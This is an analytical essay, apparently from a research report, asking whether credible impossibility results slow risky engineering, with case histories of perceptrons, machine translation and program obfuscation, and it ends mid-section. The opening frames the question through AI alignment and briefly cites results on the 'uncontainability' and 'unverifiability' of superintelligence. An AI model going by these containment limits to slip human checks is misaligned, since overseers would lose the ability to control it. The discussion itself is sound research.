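# Do credible impossibility results slow down risky engineering?

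## What an impossibility result says, and what counts as slowing down

An impossibility result is a credible finding that nobody can reach some stated goal. Mathematicians, physicists and engineers have produced many of them, and a few concern technologies that can do serious harm. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) hope that people would stop building a dangerous technology if such a result showed that no engineer could ever remove a particular danger. Their concern is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, or act within human interests. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a clear enough proof that alignment is impossible would greatly strengthen the push for regulation. Older technologies offer a partial test of that hope, because there are records of much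 of what engineers and their funders did after earlier impossibility results.

There are two kinds of impossibility result. An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that no method of a defined class can achieve a defined goal. An infeasibility finding is an unproven judgement, based on calculation, evidence or expertise, that a goal is out of reach in practice. Infeasibility findings can be wrong. Readers who commented on Richard Lipton's blog post *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (2009) recalled two examples about flight. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1901 that long-distance flight was impossible, and in October 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take mathematicians and mechanics one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. A theorem with a correct proof cannot be wrong in this way, but it may concern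 a different goal from the one people care about.

Either kind of result can rule out a capability, a safeguard or verification. A capability is what the technology is built to do. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, rule out a perpetual motion machine. A safeguard is meant to keep the technology from doing harm. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a result that rules out one safeguard, "uncontainability", which means that no procedure can recognise in advance every harmful intent of a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks). Verification means showing, before or during use, that a system meets its requirement. The same survey lists "unverifiability", which means that no general method can confirm the behaviour of every piece of software.

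Whether an impossibility result slows down risky engineering probably depends more on what it rules out than on how strong the proof is. If a capability is impossible, there is no reason to spend money on it. But if only the safeguard or the verification is impossible, the machine is still as useful as before, so whoever wanted it still has a motive to build it. A proof that nobody can align advanced AI would be of the second kind.

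### Why a theorem covers a class of methods

Physicists call their impossibility theorems "no-go theorems". *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines them as showing that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so at least one of the assumptions must be given up. The theorem doesn't determine which one. This definition is useful in other fields too, and two old examples from mathematics illustrate it.

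The halting problem is to write a program that can determine, for any program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such program exists. If such a program, H, did exist, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D. D reads the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. It loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D.

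Turing had shown that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop. In 1951 Henry Rice generalised this to any question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, a checker that could always determine whether a program ever prints the word "fire" could also solve the halting problem. We could take any program P, suppress everything it prints, and add a last line that prints "fire". The new program would print the word exactly when P stops.

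These theorems rule out a single method that is right about every program, but many individual programs are easy to analyze. A loop that runs a fixed number of times obviously stops. A less obvious example is a loop with two positive whole numbers, x and y, that ends when either reaches zero. Each pass either lowers x by one and raises y by one, or just lowers y by one. The quantity 2x + y falls by one on every pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop must stop. Software can search for quantities like this automatically, as long as it may answer "unknown" when it finds none.

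Byron Cook of Microsoft and his collaborators built a tool of this sort, called Terminator, which found subtle errors in Microsoft's own software. In a 2011 editorial in *Communications of the ACM*, Moshe Vardi took this as a reason for computer scientists to drop what he called their "unsolvability phobia". He argued that programmers almost never write programs that stop for deep reasons, and that engineering methods are meant to provide confidence rather than a mathematical guarantee. Brcic and Yampolskiy reached a compatible conclusion about theorems of this family in AI, which is that they rule out a 100% guarantee. Someone who would settle for 99.9% can accept such a theorem and continue working.

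In the halting problem the class consists of cases. In angle trisection it consists of tools. The ancient problem is to divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can. Take an angle of 60°. Trisecting it means constructing 20°, and therefore a length equal to cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4 cos³ θ − 3 cos θ turns this into finding a root of

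8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

A ruler and compass can draw only lines and circles, and finding where these cross requires solving at most a quadratic equation. Every length they can produce therefore comes from repeated square roots, and the lowest-degree equation with rational coefficients for such a length has a degree that is a power of two. The equation for cos 20° has degree three and does not factor into smaller ones, so a ruler and compass cannot construct that length.

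The problem does have a solution, however, if the ruler has two marks on it, and tradition credits that solution to Archimedes. Suppose the angle has its corner at B, with one arm along a straight line and a point A on the other arm, as far from B as the two marks are from each other. You draw the circle around B through A and extend the straight line backwards beyond B. Then you keep the ruler's edge on A and slide it until one mark is on the circle, at C, and the other is on the extended line, at D. The lengths AB, BC and CD are now equal, so triangles ABC and BCD are isosceles. If the angle at D is b, it follows that the angle at A is 2b and the original angle is 3b. This doesn't contradict Wantzel's proof, which applies only to a compass and an unmarked ruler.

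### Lipton's argument and the replies to it

Lipton, a computer scientist, thought that most impossibility proofs deserve suspicion. He illustrated this with a cartoon in which men defending a wooden fort see burning arrows coming over the wall, and one asks whether the attackers are allowed to do that. An impossibility proof rules out only the methods it covers. If nobody can solve a problem with methods of class X, Lipton advises looking hard at methods outside X and checking whether X was ever a complete list. A workaround is a method that reaches the practical goal by dropping an assumption of the impossibility result.

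He applied the rule to his own work. He and David Dobkin had proved a minimum number of steps for solving the knapsack problem (choosing items to fit a limit) with programs that use only linear comparisons. He told a commenter that the proof showed only that one needs either more comparisons or non-linear ones. A follow-up on the same blog, *No Go Theorems* (2013), describes theorems that rule out a whole style of proof for settling P versus NP, the largest open question in computer science. One of them implies that a successful proof must use details of how computing machines work, which comes close to giving researchers directions.

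Lipton's historical cases are uneven as evidence. He described an early twentieth-century paper with a careful proof that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The proof relied on the unstated and false assumption that a rocket's mass stays constant as it burns fuel. But Lipton had lost the citation and asked his readers to find it, and he doubted that Lord Kelvin ever made the famous remark about flying machines. His example from quantum cryptography is firmer. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard designed a way to exchange secret keys that the laws of quantum mechanics were supposed to make unbreakable. The proof depended on the light source emitting one photon at a time, but real sources sometimes emit several, and an eavesdropper can exploit the extra ones to get around the impossibility result that was meant to protect the keys.

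Several readers thought that Lipton had undersold such proofs. One of them, "Pro-IP", pointed out that Kurt Gödel's theorems destroyed a decades-long research programme to put all of mathematics on one provably consistent foundation. Pro-IP also argued that practice adapts to the cases of a problem it can solve, so people say that the hard cases "don't arise in practice" and forget what else would have been possible. Another reader cited Claude Shannon's limit on how much information a noisy channel can carry, which engineers routinely use in current designs. A mathematician who works on tilings explained that no algorithm can decide, for every set of shapes, whether the shapes will cover a plane without gaps, and that this guarantees that there are strange sets worth hunting for. In 2018 someone asked how Lipton proposed to look outside the laws of thermodynamics for a way to build a perpetual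 motion machine.

That last question has no good answer, and Lipton's advice is limited because some assumptions are harder to drop than others. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) compares a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows only that one setting fails to open the lock. The paper's main example is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet a short list of fairness conditions. Researchers kept studying voting after Arrow's result. They weakened one condition after another, replaced rankings with grades, and questioned the framework itself. Giving up on fair rules has been the least popular response in that literature.

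The same paper describes a decision from the mid-1990s, when the US Forest Service had to plan land use around a proposed oil and gas lease in the Shoshone National Forest. An oil company, local industries and government bodies all had different preferences. Taken at face value, Arrow's theorem meant that no fair procedure existed. But the legally required environmental statement put the alternatives into a natural order, and with such an order a majority winner can exist. The Service also needed only a plan that the parties would regard as fair and not challenge, which is a looser goal than the one the theorem rules out. Freeborn and colleagues contrast this with Bell's theorem in physics, which rules out local hidden-variable theories of quantum phenomena. Most physicists accept that result because they are unwilling to give up the theorem's assumptions.

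Whether an impossibility theorem stops anyone depends a good deal on how hard the easiest workaround is and how closely the goal the theorem rules out matches the practical one. Gödel's result ended Hilbert's programme because it ruled out what the programme aimed to achieve.

### How to tell whether a result slowed anything

Experts can fully accept an impossibility result while the work goes on as before, so their agreement is poor evidence of slowing. Five measures are better evidence. The most direct is how much governments and investors spent on the technology before and after the result. Staff numbers show whether researchers left the field or only moved to another approach within it. Deployments are the reactors, missiles or vehicles that people put into use. Legal permission is a separate measure because a legislature or regulator can forbid the next step before spending, staffing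 or deployments change. Delay in years suits cases where the work stopped and later resumed. These measures can disagree, and a field that loses funding for one method while a rival method grows has changed direction more than it has slowed.

Each measure needs a comparison with what would probably have happened without the impossibility result. Budgets fall because of recessions, elections, cost overruns and better competing products, and people can wrongly credit a theorem published in the same year. Pro-IP's remark about adaptation suggests that budgets can also understate a theorem's effect, since they don't record projects that nobody proposed because everyone knew the limit.

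A decline that began before an impossibility result can be mistaken for its effect. In 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped reviewing purported solutions to angle trisection, cube duplication and circle squaring. Wantzel's impossibility proof for the first two came in 1837, and Ferdinand Lindemann's for the third in 1882. The Academy acted on what mathematicians already believed. According to Lützen (2009), in *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, most of them had thought trisection and duplication impossible since late antiquity, and Wantzel's proof went almost unnoticed for a hundred years, although it appeared in a leading journal. The proof also contained a gap that apparently nobody pointed out until recently.

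Amateurs ignored both the Academy and the proofs, and kept sending in solutions for centuries. In Denmark their numbers have dropped sharply in recent decades, but Lützen (2011), in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*, doubts that the theorems contributed to the drop. He attributes it to schools now teaching too little geometry for most children ever to meet the problems, though he admits he has not checked this statistically.

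The choice of cases can also mislead. Lipton's list consists largely of proofs that somebody got around, and the flight predictions are famous because aeroplanes fly. Nobody retells the correct warnings about machines that were never built. The research group AI Impacts selects in the opposite direction. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone gave up large gains from a technology out of concern for harm to others. Its table of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* records the actors, the value they passed up, the period and the explanation. The group's summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials (experiments that deliberately infect volunteers). This is a sensible way to document restraint, but it cannot show how often people hold back, because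 only cases in which somebody did are included. It would be fairer to start with impossibility findings, including the dull ones, and only then look up what happened to the work.

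## Neural networks and machine translation in the 1960s

Early AI research produced one impossibility result of each kind. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published theorems about what a simple neural network cannot compute. In 1960 the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued, without a proof, that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. US funding for both lines of research later shrank, and people often say that the impossibility results killed both fields. Both results rule out a capability, so they should be among the more likely to slow engineering. Few people at the time saw either technology as dangerous, so these cases bear on whether such results can slow engineering at all, but not on how people weigh danger.

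### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptron was a machine that learned to classify pictures. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built the first one, the Mark 1, with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). It had a "retina" of 400 light sensors and 512 association units, each of which received signals from at most 40 sensors. The association units passed signals to eight output units. Each output unit multiplied its incoming signals by weights, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. A learning rule adjusted the weights after a wrong answer. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights solves a task, the rule will find one that does after a finite number of corrections.

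Expectations for the perceptron far exceeded what it had been shown to do. In July 1958, the Office of Naval Research showed the press an experiment in which a simulated perceptron had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

Rosenblatt's guarantee is worthless for a task that no setting of the weights can solve. The simplest such task is exclusive-or, where the unit has two inputs and should fire when exactly one of them is on. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

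- both inputs off, so the unit must stay silent: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on, so it must fire: w₁ > t
- only the second on, so it must fire: w₂ > t
- both on, so it must stay silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

A single extra unit solves the problem. This "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends a signal of −2 to the output unit. With both input weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit now computes exclusive-or. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that they knew both the limit and the remedy long before 1969. In a 1961 review of the field, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as the example and noted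 that networks with several layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a good rule for training such networks.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity on n inputs only if at least one of its association units looks at all n. Computing parity means determining whether the number of inputs that are on is odd. They allowed any number of association units and let each unit compute any function of the inputs it sees, restricting only how many inputs a unit can see. Popular accounts often treat exclusive-or, the two-input case of parity, as their contribution, but their general result is much stronger.

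The proof exploits the fact that parity doesn't depend on which inputs are on, only on how many. Suppose that a machine computes parity and that none of its units sees more than k inputs. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If we shuffle the inputs in any way, the shuffled machine still computes parity. We can therefore average the output unit's total over all possible shuffles. The average is still above the threshold when an odd number of inputs are on, and not above it when the number is even.
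2. This average depends only on m, the number of inputs that are on. Call it P(m).
3. Any function of k on-off inputs is a weighted sum of products of at most k of them. A product of j inputs equals 1 only when all j are on, and the fraction of shuffles in which this happens is m(m−1)…(m−j+1) divided by n(n−1)…(n−j+1). This is a polynomial in m of degree j, so P(m) is a polynomial of degree at most k.
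4. As m goes from 0 to n, P(m) has to cross the threshold n times, once between each whole number and the next. (If some total lands exactly on the threshold, we can raise the threshold very slightly.) A polynomial needs a degree of at least n to do this, so k is at least n.

Each association unit in the Mark 1 was connected to at most 40 of its 400 sensors, so no amount of training could have enabled the machine to compute whether the number of active sensors was odd or even (their parity).

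Minsky and Papert also studied connectedness, the problem of telling whether a figure is all in one piece. If each association unit sees only a small circle of the retina, no unit sees both ends of a long figure. Such a figure can be drawn in two pieces so that changing either end joins them, but changing both ends leaves it in two pieces again. Each change adds a fixed amount to the output unit's total, regardless of what happens at the other end. If each amount is enough to push the total over the threshold by itself, the two together also push it over, so the machine wrongly classifies the last figure as connected, which is the exclusive-or problem on a larger scale.

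These results concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. On machines with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered a short "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and added that somebody might still find a powerful learning theorem. In this report's terms, the book contained several impossibility theorems about single-layer machines and one infeasibility finding about multilayer machines. Most readers conflated the two. Papert complained in 1988 that AI researchers had used the book as a proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

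Rosenblatt's colleagues objected that the theorems missed the point. The mathematician David Block wrote in a 1970 review that people cannot see parity either, since nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. He also thought Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the finished structure. Block's logic seems right, but it did not give anyone a way to train the better machines he had in mind.

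### Did the book end the funding?

According to the usual story, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* slowed neural network research. Minsky told it this way too in a 1981 interview, recalling that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion, and in a new edition of the book Minsky and Papert argued that progress had already nearly stopped before the original came out, for lack of basic theory. Minsky similarly told Olazaran that the trouble had been a shortage of good ideas. Each account was the more flattering one when it was given, so the chronology is better evidence than either.

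The dates mostly support the later version. Three American groups led the work on perceptron-like machines, and two of them had moved on before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried for years to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Around 1965 or 1966 it moved to adaptive filters, which used the same learning rule for a single unit and worked very well. Engineers later used them in antennas, modems and telephone echo cancellers. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), money for a neural network machine called Minos ran out at about the same time. Charles Rosen's team hired one of Minsky's former students, learned the programming language LISP, and spent 18 months to two years persuading the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's research agency, to pay for a mobile robot.

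Rosenblatt carried on, but with little money. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research grants at ONR, told Olazaran that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give projects hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt wanted to build large machines but never got ARPA's support. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book, and thought this was because the work promised no large practical benefit. Rosenblatt also lacked a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War.

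After Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, a Cornell colleague gave a different account. The colleague said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in funding until quite recently, and blamed its loss on the Mansfield Amendment, which required research in the 1970 defence budget to have a direct military use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on the amounts, but the book isn't blamed in either, and both are consistent with the sharp slowdown in the growth of federal research funding from about 1965.

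The arguments in *Perceptrons* could have done their damage before the book was published in 1969, so that year is not a clean dividing line. Minsky had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961 and had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences before that. Work on the book began around 1963, and preprints reportedly circulated from about 1965, when the laboratories were changing course. Minsky also consulted for SRI, and Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

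The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* probably did slow neural network research somewhat. But the researchers at Stanford and SRI mainly described a practical failure to Olazaran. They could not train multilayer networks, and none of the theorems addressed that problem. Competition for funding also helped to produce the theorems. Papert wrote in 1988 that some of the drive behind the book came from seeing "funding and research energy" go to what he and Minsky considered misleading uses of neural networks. The two worked on symbolic AI, a rival approach that represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and that ARPA favoured. It would therefore be odd to treat the theorems as an outside shock to funding.

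The book probably mattered more afterwards, by making it harder for neural network research to recover. Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, says that he took a way of training multilayer networks to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and got a dismissive reply. Minsky remembered the idea when Olazaran interviewed him, and said that it had seemed too slow to be practical. Werbos's thesis committee was also doubtful, and he applied the method to political forecasting instead. This account relies on Werbos's recollection, and people later disputed who invented the method first, but Papert agreed that anyone who wanted to work on such a method at the time would not have got much funding.

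Work on neural networks held up better in Europe than in the United States during the 1970s, and several important researchers were in Japan, even though researchers in Europe and Japan could read the same theorems. This suggests that the American decline was so deep partly because of who controlled the funding. The comparison is imperfect, because the European work was closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI.

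### How back-propagation got round the theorems

Training a network with a hidden layer requires knowing how much each hidden unit contributed to an error. This is easy for an output unit, because the trainer knows what its output should have been, but no one specifies what a hidden unit's output should be. The hard threshold adds to the problem, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the unit's output unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

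Back-propagation replaces the hard threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. If s is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs, its output is o = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Small changes in weights now cause small changes in output, and calculus can trace them through the network. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each output unit k with desired output dₖ, compute the error signal δₖ = (dₖ − oₖ) oₖ (1 − oₖ).
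2. For each hidden unit j, add up the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection: δⱼ = oⱼ (1 − oⱼ) Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ. This is the backward step that gives the method its name.
3. Change the weight from each unit i to each unit j by a small multiple of δⱼ oᵢ, and repeat with the next example.

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version of backpropagation that caught on. Others had the idea earlier. Rosenblatt had used the term "back-propagating" for error correction in 1962 but had no satisfactory method. Control engineers had used similar mathematics for years, Werbos had described his version in 1974, and David Parker and Yann LeCun had each arrived at something similar by 1985.

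Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems about single-layer machines still hold. Back-propagation gets around them by training networks with more than one layer, but it lacks the original perceptron's guarantee of finding a solution whenever one exists. It works by reducing the total error, and can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. Minsky objected to this and to the roughly hundred thousand repetitions that training typically took, but most users were satisfied with a network that usually learned something useful.

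In 1988 Minsky and Papert renewed their criticism in a new edition of *Perceptrons*, but according to Olazaran it had no decisive effect this time. The same two people presented the same theorems as in 1969, but researchers now had a method that worked, and computing had become much cheaper.

Papert remarked that the famous experiments of 1986 were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s. If so, hardware does not explain the delay, and neglect of the approach may have set American research back by about a decade. But Widrow, Rosen and Rosenblatt had all looked for a training method while they still had money and enthusiasm, and had not found one. The theorems therefore probably caused much less than the whole delay.

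### The box in the pen

Machine translation also began with a demonstration that raised expectations too high. As Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, IBM and Georgetown University showed a Russian-to-English system in New York in January 1954. The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the demonstration led people to expect high-quality automatic translation within a few years.

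Bar-Hillel thought that this expectation was misleading the field and its sponsors. He first made the case at length in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), which he wrote for ONR's Information Systems Branch, the same office that was paying for Rosenblatt's perceptron. The full argument came a year later, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). It depends on a very short story. A boy called John is looking for his toy box, finds it, and is happy. The sentence that reports where he found it is:

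The box was in the pen.

"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any competent reader takes "pen" to mean the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do so.

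Bar-Hillel's reason was that the words alone don't show which kind of pen is meant. Readers know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, so they know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that an ambiguous word's meaning could be determined from enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for an intelligent reader, who supplies the missing knowledge. A program that only looked for related words nearby would interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but would misinterpret "The inkstand was in the pen".

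Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that one could give the machine the knowledge it needed. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Even that would not be enough, because people know endlessly many things they have never stored. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. The machine would have to draw such inferences when it needed them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do this.

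He also warned against judging how much work remained by the progress so far. He estimated that the best methods would still leave five or six words in an average twenty-word Russian scientific sentence with more than one possible translation. That would reduce the possible versions of the sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, but he argued that eliminating the rest would take many times the effort of everything before it, and that some of this work would remain impossible.

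Despite its title, Bar-Hillel's paper is an infeasibility finding, not a proof. Its example shows that translation sometimes requires knowledge about the world. The paper also claims that a machine could not have this knowledge, but the support for that claim is that nobody in 1960 knew how to provide it. Bar-Hillel accordingly wavers between ruling out any "imaginable program" and limiting his claim to "the foreseeable future". The weaker claim, about the foreseeable future, held for about half a century.

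He did not want the work to stop either. He conceded that sentences like this one might be rare in scientific papers, and that whole articles might contain none. But as long as some occurred, he argued, a human editor would have to check the machine's output, and accepting this would free researchers to design a good partnership between editor and machine. He attached the impossibility argument to a survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which has a section presenting partly mechanised, high-quality translation as attainable in the near future.

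### The committee that counted the cost

The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for most American research on machine translation. In 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in April 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. Its members included linguists and computer scientists, some of whom had worked on machine translation.

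In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC distinguished two reasons for funding machine translation research, its scientific interest and its promise of cheaper, better or more urgently needed translations. The committee found that sponsors had mostly had the practical reason in mind, so it studied translation as a business. It asked whether there was a shortage of translators, how good the machines' output was, and what each method cost.

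There was no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington listed about 500 translators and had no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that gave work to specialists working from home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee said it was puzzled by plans to spend large sums on mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry" of fewer than 5,000 people.

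The machine translations were poor. One study that the committee relied on gave readers the same Russian documents in three forms: a human translation, the Air Force's raw machine translation, and the machine translation edited by a human. With physics texts, readers of the raw machine translation were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of the human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing reduced the comprehension gap to 13%. It hardly helped with earth science texts, where comprehension was 25% lower for the raw version and 23% lower for the edited one.

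Editing the machine's output also removed most of the savings. The committee had 23 translators translate one passage and correct a machine's version of another. They averaged about nine words a minute at both tasks, and the fastest translator slowed from 19.5 words a minute when translating to 9.2 when correcting. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project's edited machine translations had also taken slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations.

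For its cost comparison, the committee imagined an agency with 50 analysts who needed 11 million words of Russian a year.

| Method | Quality, in the committee's judgement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Edited machine translation | Fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators using machine-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
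| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Unedited machine translation | Unsatisfactory | over $80,000 |

It pointed out that the agency could also hire analysts who read Russian and spend nothing on translation.

Unedited output was by far the cheapest, so the committee needed another reason to reject it, and found one in the readers' time. Raw machine translation cost $7.63 per thousand Russian words, against $21.60 for the Joint Publications Research Service, a saving of $13.97. But people took twice as long to read it, which at an analyst's pay came to 80 cents per reader for every thousand words. With N readers, the net saving is

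13.97 − 0.80 N dollars,

which becomes a loss from the eighteenth reader onwards. At one agency about 90% of translations went out in 175 copies, so by this calculation raw machine translation was hugely wasteful. This is the weakest part of the comparison. The committee counted every copy as a reader, although it worried elsewhere that agencies were producing translations nobody read. With fewer real readers the raw output would have looked much cheaper, if still unpleasant to use.

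The committee concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science and to pay for practical improvements such as machine-made glossaries. In a West German trial, translators using ordinary dictionaries took 66% more time on average than those using such a glossary. In a separate statement, Pierce estimated that computational linguistics needed $2.5 million to $3 million a year. The Academy's reviewers had asked for the statement because they feared that agencies would read the report by itself and stop funding the linguists too.

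### The argument or the price?

The figures the committee collected for a decade of federal support, which totaled $19.8 million, allow a test of Bar-Hillel's influence. The table shows Air Force spending by fiscal year and NSF grants by year of award, in millions of dollars. The NSF figure for 1965 covers only the first half of the year.

| Year | Air Force | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
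| 1959 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 1960 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 1961 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1962 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 1963 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1964 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| 1965 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

It is difficult to find the general fall in spending that should have followed if Bar-Hillel's argument of 1959 and 1960 had persuaded the funders of machine translation. The Air Force cut its spending by 60% between 1960 and 1962, but by 1964, when its translation system at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio became fully operational, it was spending more than ever. The NSF's grants more than tripled between 1960 and 1964. Even the Navy, which had commissioned Bar-Hillel's first report, raised its support from $50,000 in 1961 to $150,000 in 1964. The sponsors did not all count the same things as machine translation, and some of the NSF's money went to fairly basic linguistics, perhaps partly because of criticism like Bar-Hillel's.

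The decline after ALPAC is better established, though the committee's role in it may be overstated. The CIA's support for Georgetown, once among the agency's largest commitments in the field, had already ended in March 1963. By early 1967, months after the report came out, only a few American institutions still had projects, which suggests that some projects had ended before it was published. Pangeanic, a translation company, notes in a history of the report that American work did not stop suddenly, and that Wayne State University, for example, continued. Federal money was nevertheless scarce for about a decade.

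The finding that human translators were good, plentiful and cheap therefore seems to have slowed machine translation more than the argument of principle did. The committee nearly said so. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, a leading researcher, who had written that the work had hit a "semantic barrier" and that machines would have to understand what they translated. The committee accepted this point, which is very close to Bar-Hillel's, and thought that scientists should continue anyway. It then added, "Perhaps our attitude might be different if there were some pressing need".

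The two findings depended on each other. If good machine translation had been two years away, its high price in 1965 would have been a poor reason to cut research. To justify the cut, the committee had to believe both that success was distant and that nobody needed it soon. Bar-Hillel had argued only that success was distant, and that alone had not stopped the agencies from funding research.

### The same few funders, and two ways back

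In both fields, a few public officials decided whether there would be any money. Rosenblatt depended on ONR and had no other funder to turn to when ARPA wasn't interested. The three agencies that paid for machine translation appointed a single committee to advise them all. A negative judgement matters more in this setting than in a market with many independent investors, because a researcher turned down by one funder has few others to try. When neural networks came back, some of the money came from outside the earlier group of funders. Werbos told Olazaran that the System Development Foundation, a private body in California, had helped to finance the group around Rumelhart.

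The funders also had alternatives. ARPA could support symbolic AI, whose researchers could show that an ordinary computer program handles parity by counting. Readers of Russian science could get translations from the Joint Publications Research Service for little more than half the cost of edited machine translations. By their own standards, the funders therefore lost little by giving up the losing approach. Nor did this reduce the effort to build intelligent machines, and AI as a whole changed direction much more than it slowed down. Widrow's students moved into signal processing, and SRI's perceptron team built a robot that could navigate a room and plan its own actions.

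Machine translation returned first where people would accept less than Bar-Hillel's goal. The Air Force kept using machines to translate Russian and installed a new system, Systran, in 1970. In 1977 a Canadian system called METEO began to translate weather forecasts, which don't contain ambiguities like the one in Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. Around 1990 researchers at IBM had computers estimate the most likely translation from millions of sentences already translated by people, and from 2016 the large online services switched to multilayer neural networks trained by back-propagation. Bar-Hillel had assumed that someone would have to write the universal encyclopedia and enter it into the machine. Networks trained on enormous amounts of text learn much of that knowledge without anyone writing it down for them, and current language models easily interpret his example correctly.

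## Program obfuscation in cryptography

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves exactly as before but nobody can understand it. Software companies that want to hide how a program works have no substitute for obfuscation, because a customer who can run the program also has its code and can take it apart. The agencies that gave up on machine translation, by contrast, could still hire translators. In 2001 seven computer scientists proved that no general method can obfuscate programs in the strongest sense. Researchers then did little theoretical work on general methods for about a decade, after which such work increased rapidly. Companies used insecure obfuscation the whole time.

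### What a perfect obfuscator would have to do

Program obfuscation aims to produce a program that anyone can run but that reveals nothing beyond its outputs. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the example of someone who encrypts all their email and goes on holiday during an urgent project. They could leave a colleague a program that contains their secret key but decrypts only messages about that project. If the program were not obfuscated, the colleague could extract the key and read all the email. But no obfuscator can protect a secret that the program itself outputs. If a program prints a credit card number whenever someone types 0, every obfuscated version will too.

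The full version of the 2001 paper, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), made this goal precise. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is not much longer or slower. ("Not much" means at most a polynomial increase.) The remaining condition is that O(P) must be a "virtual black box", and it involves two imaginary parties:

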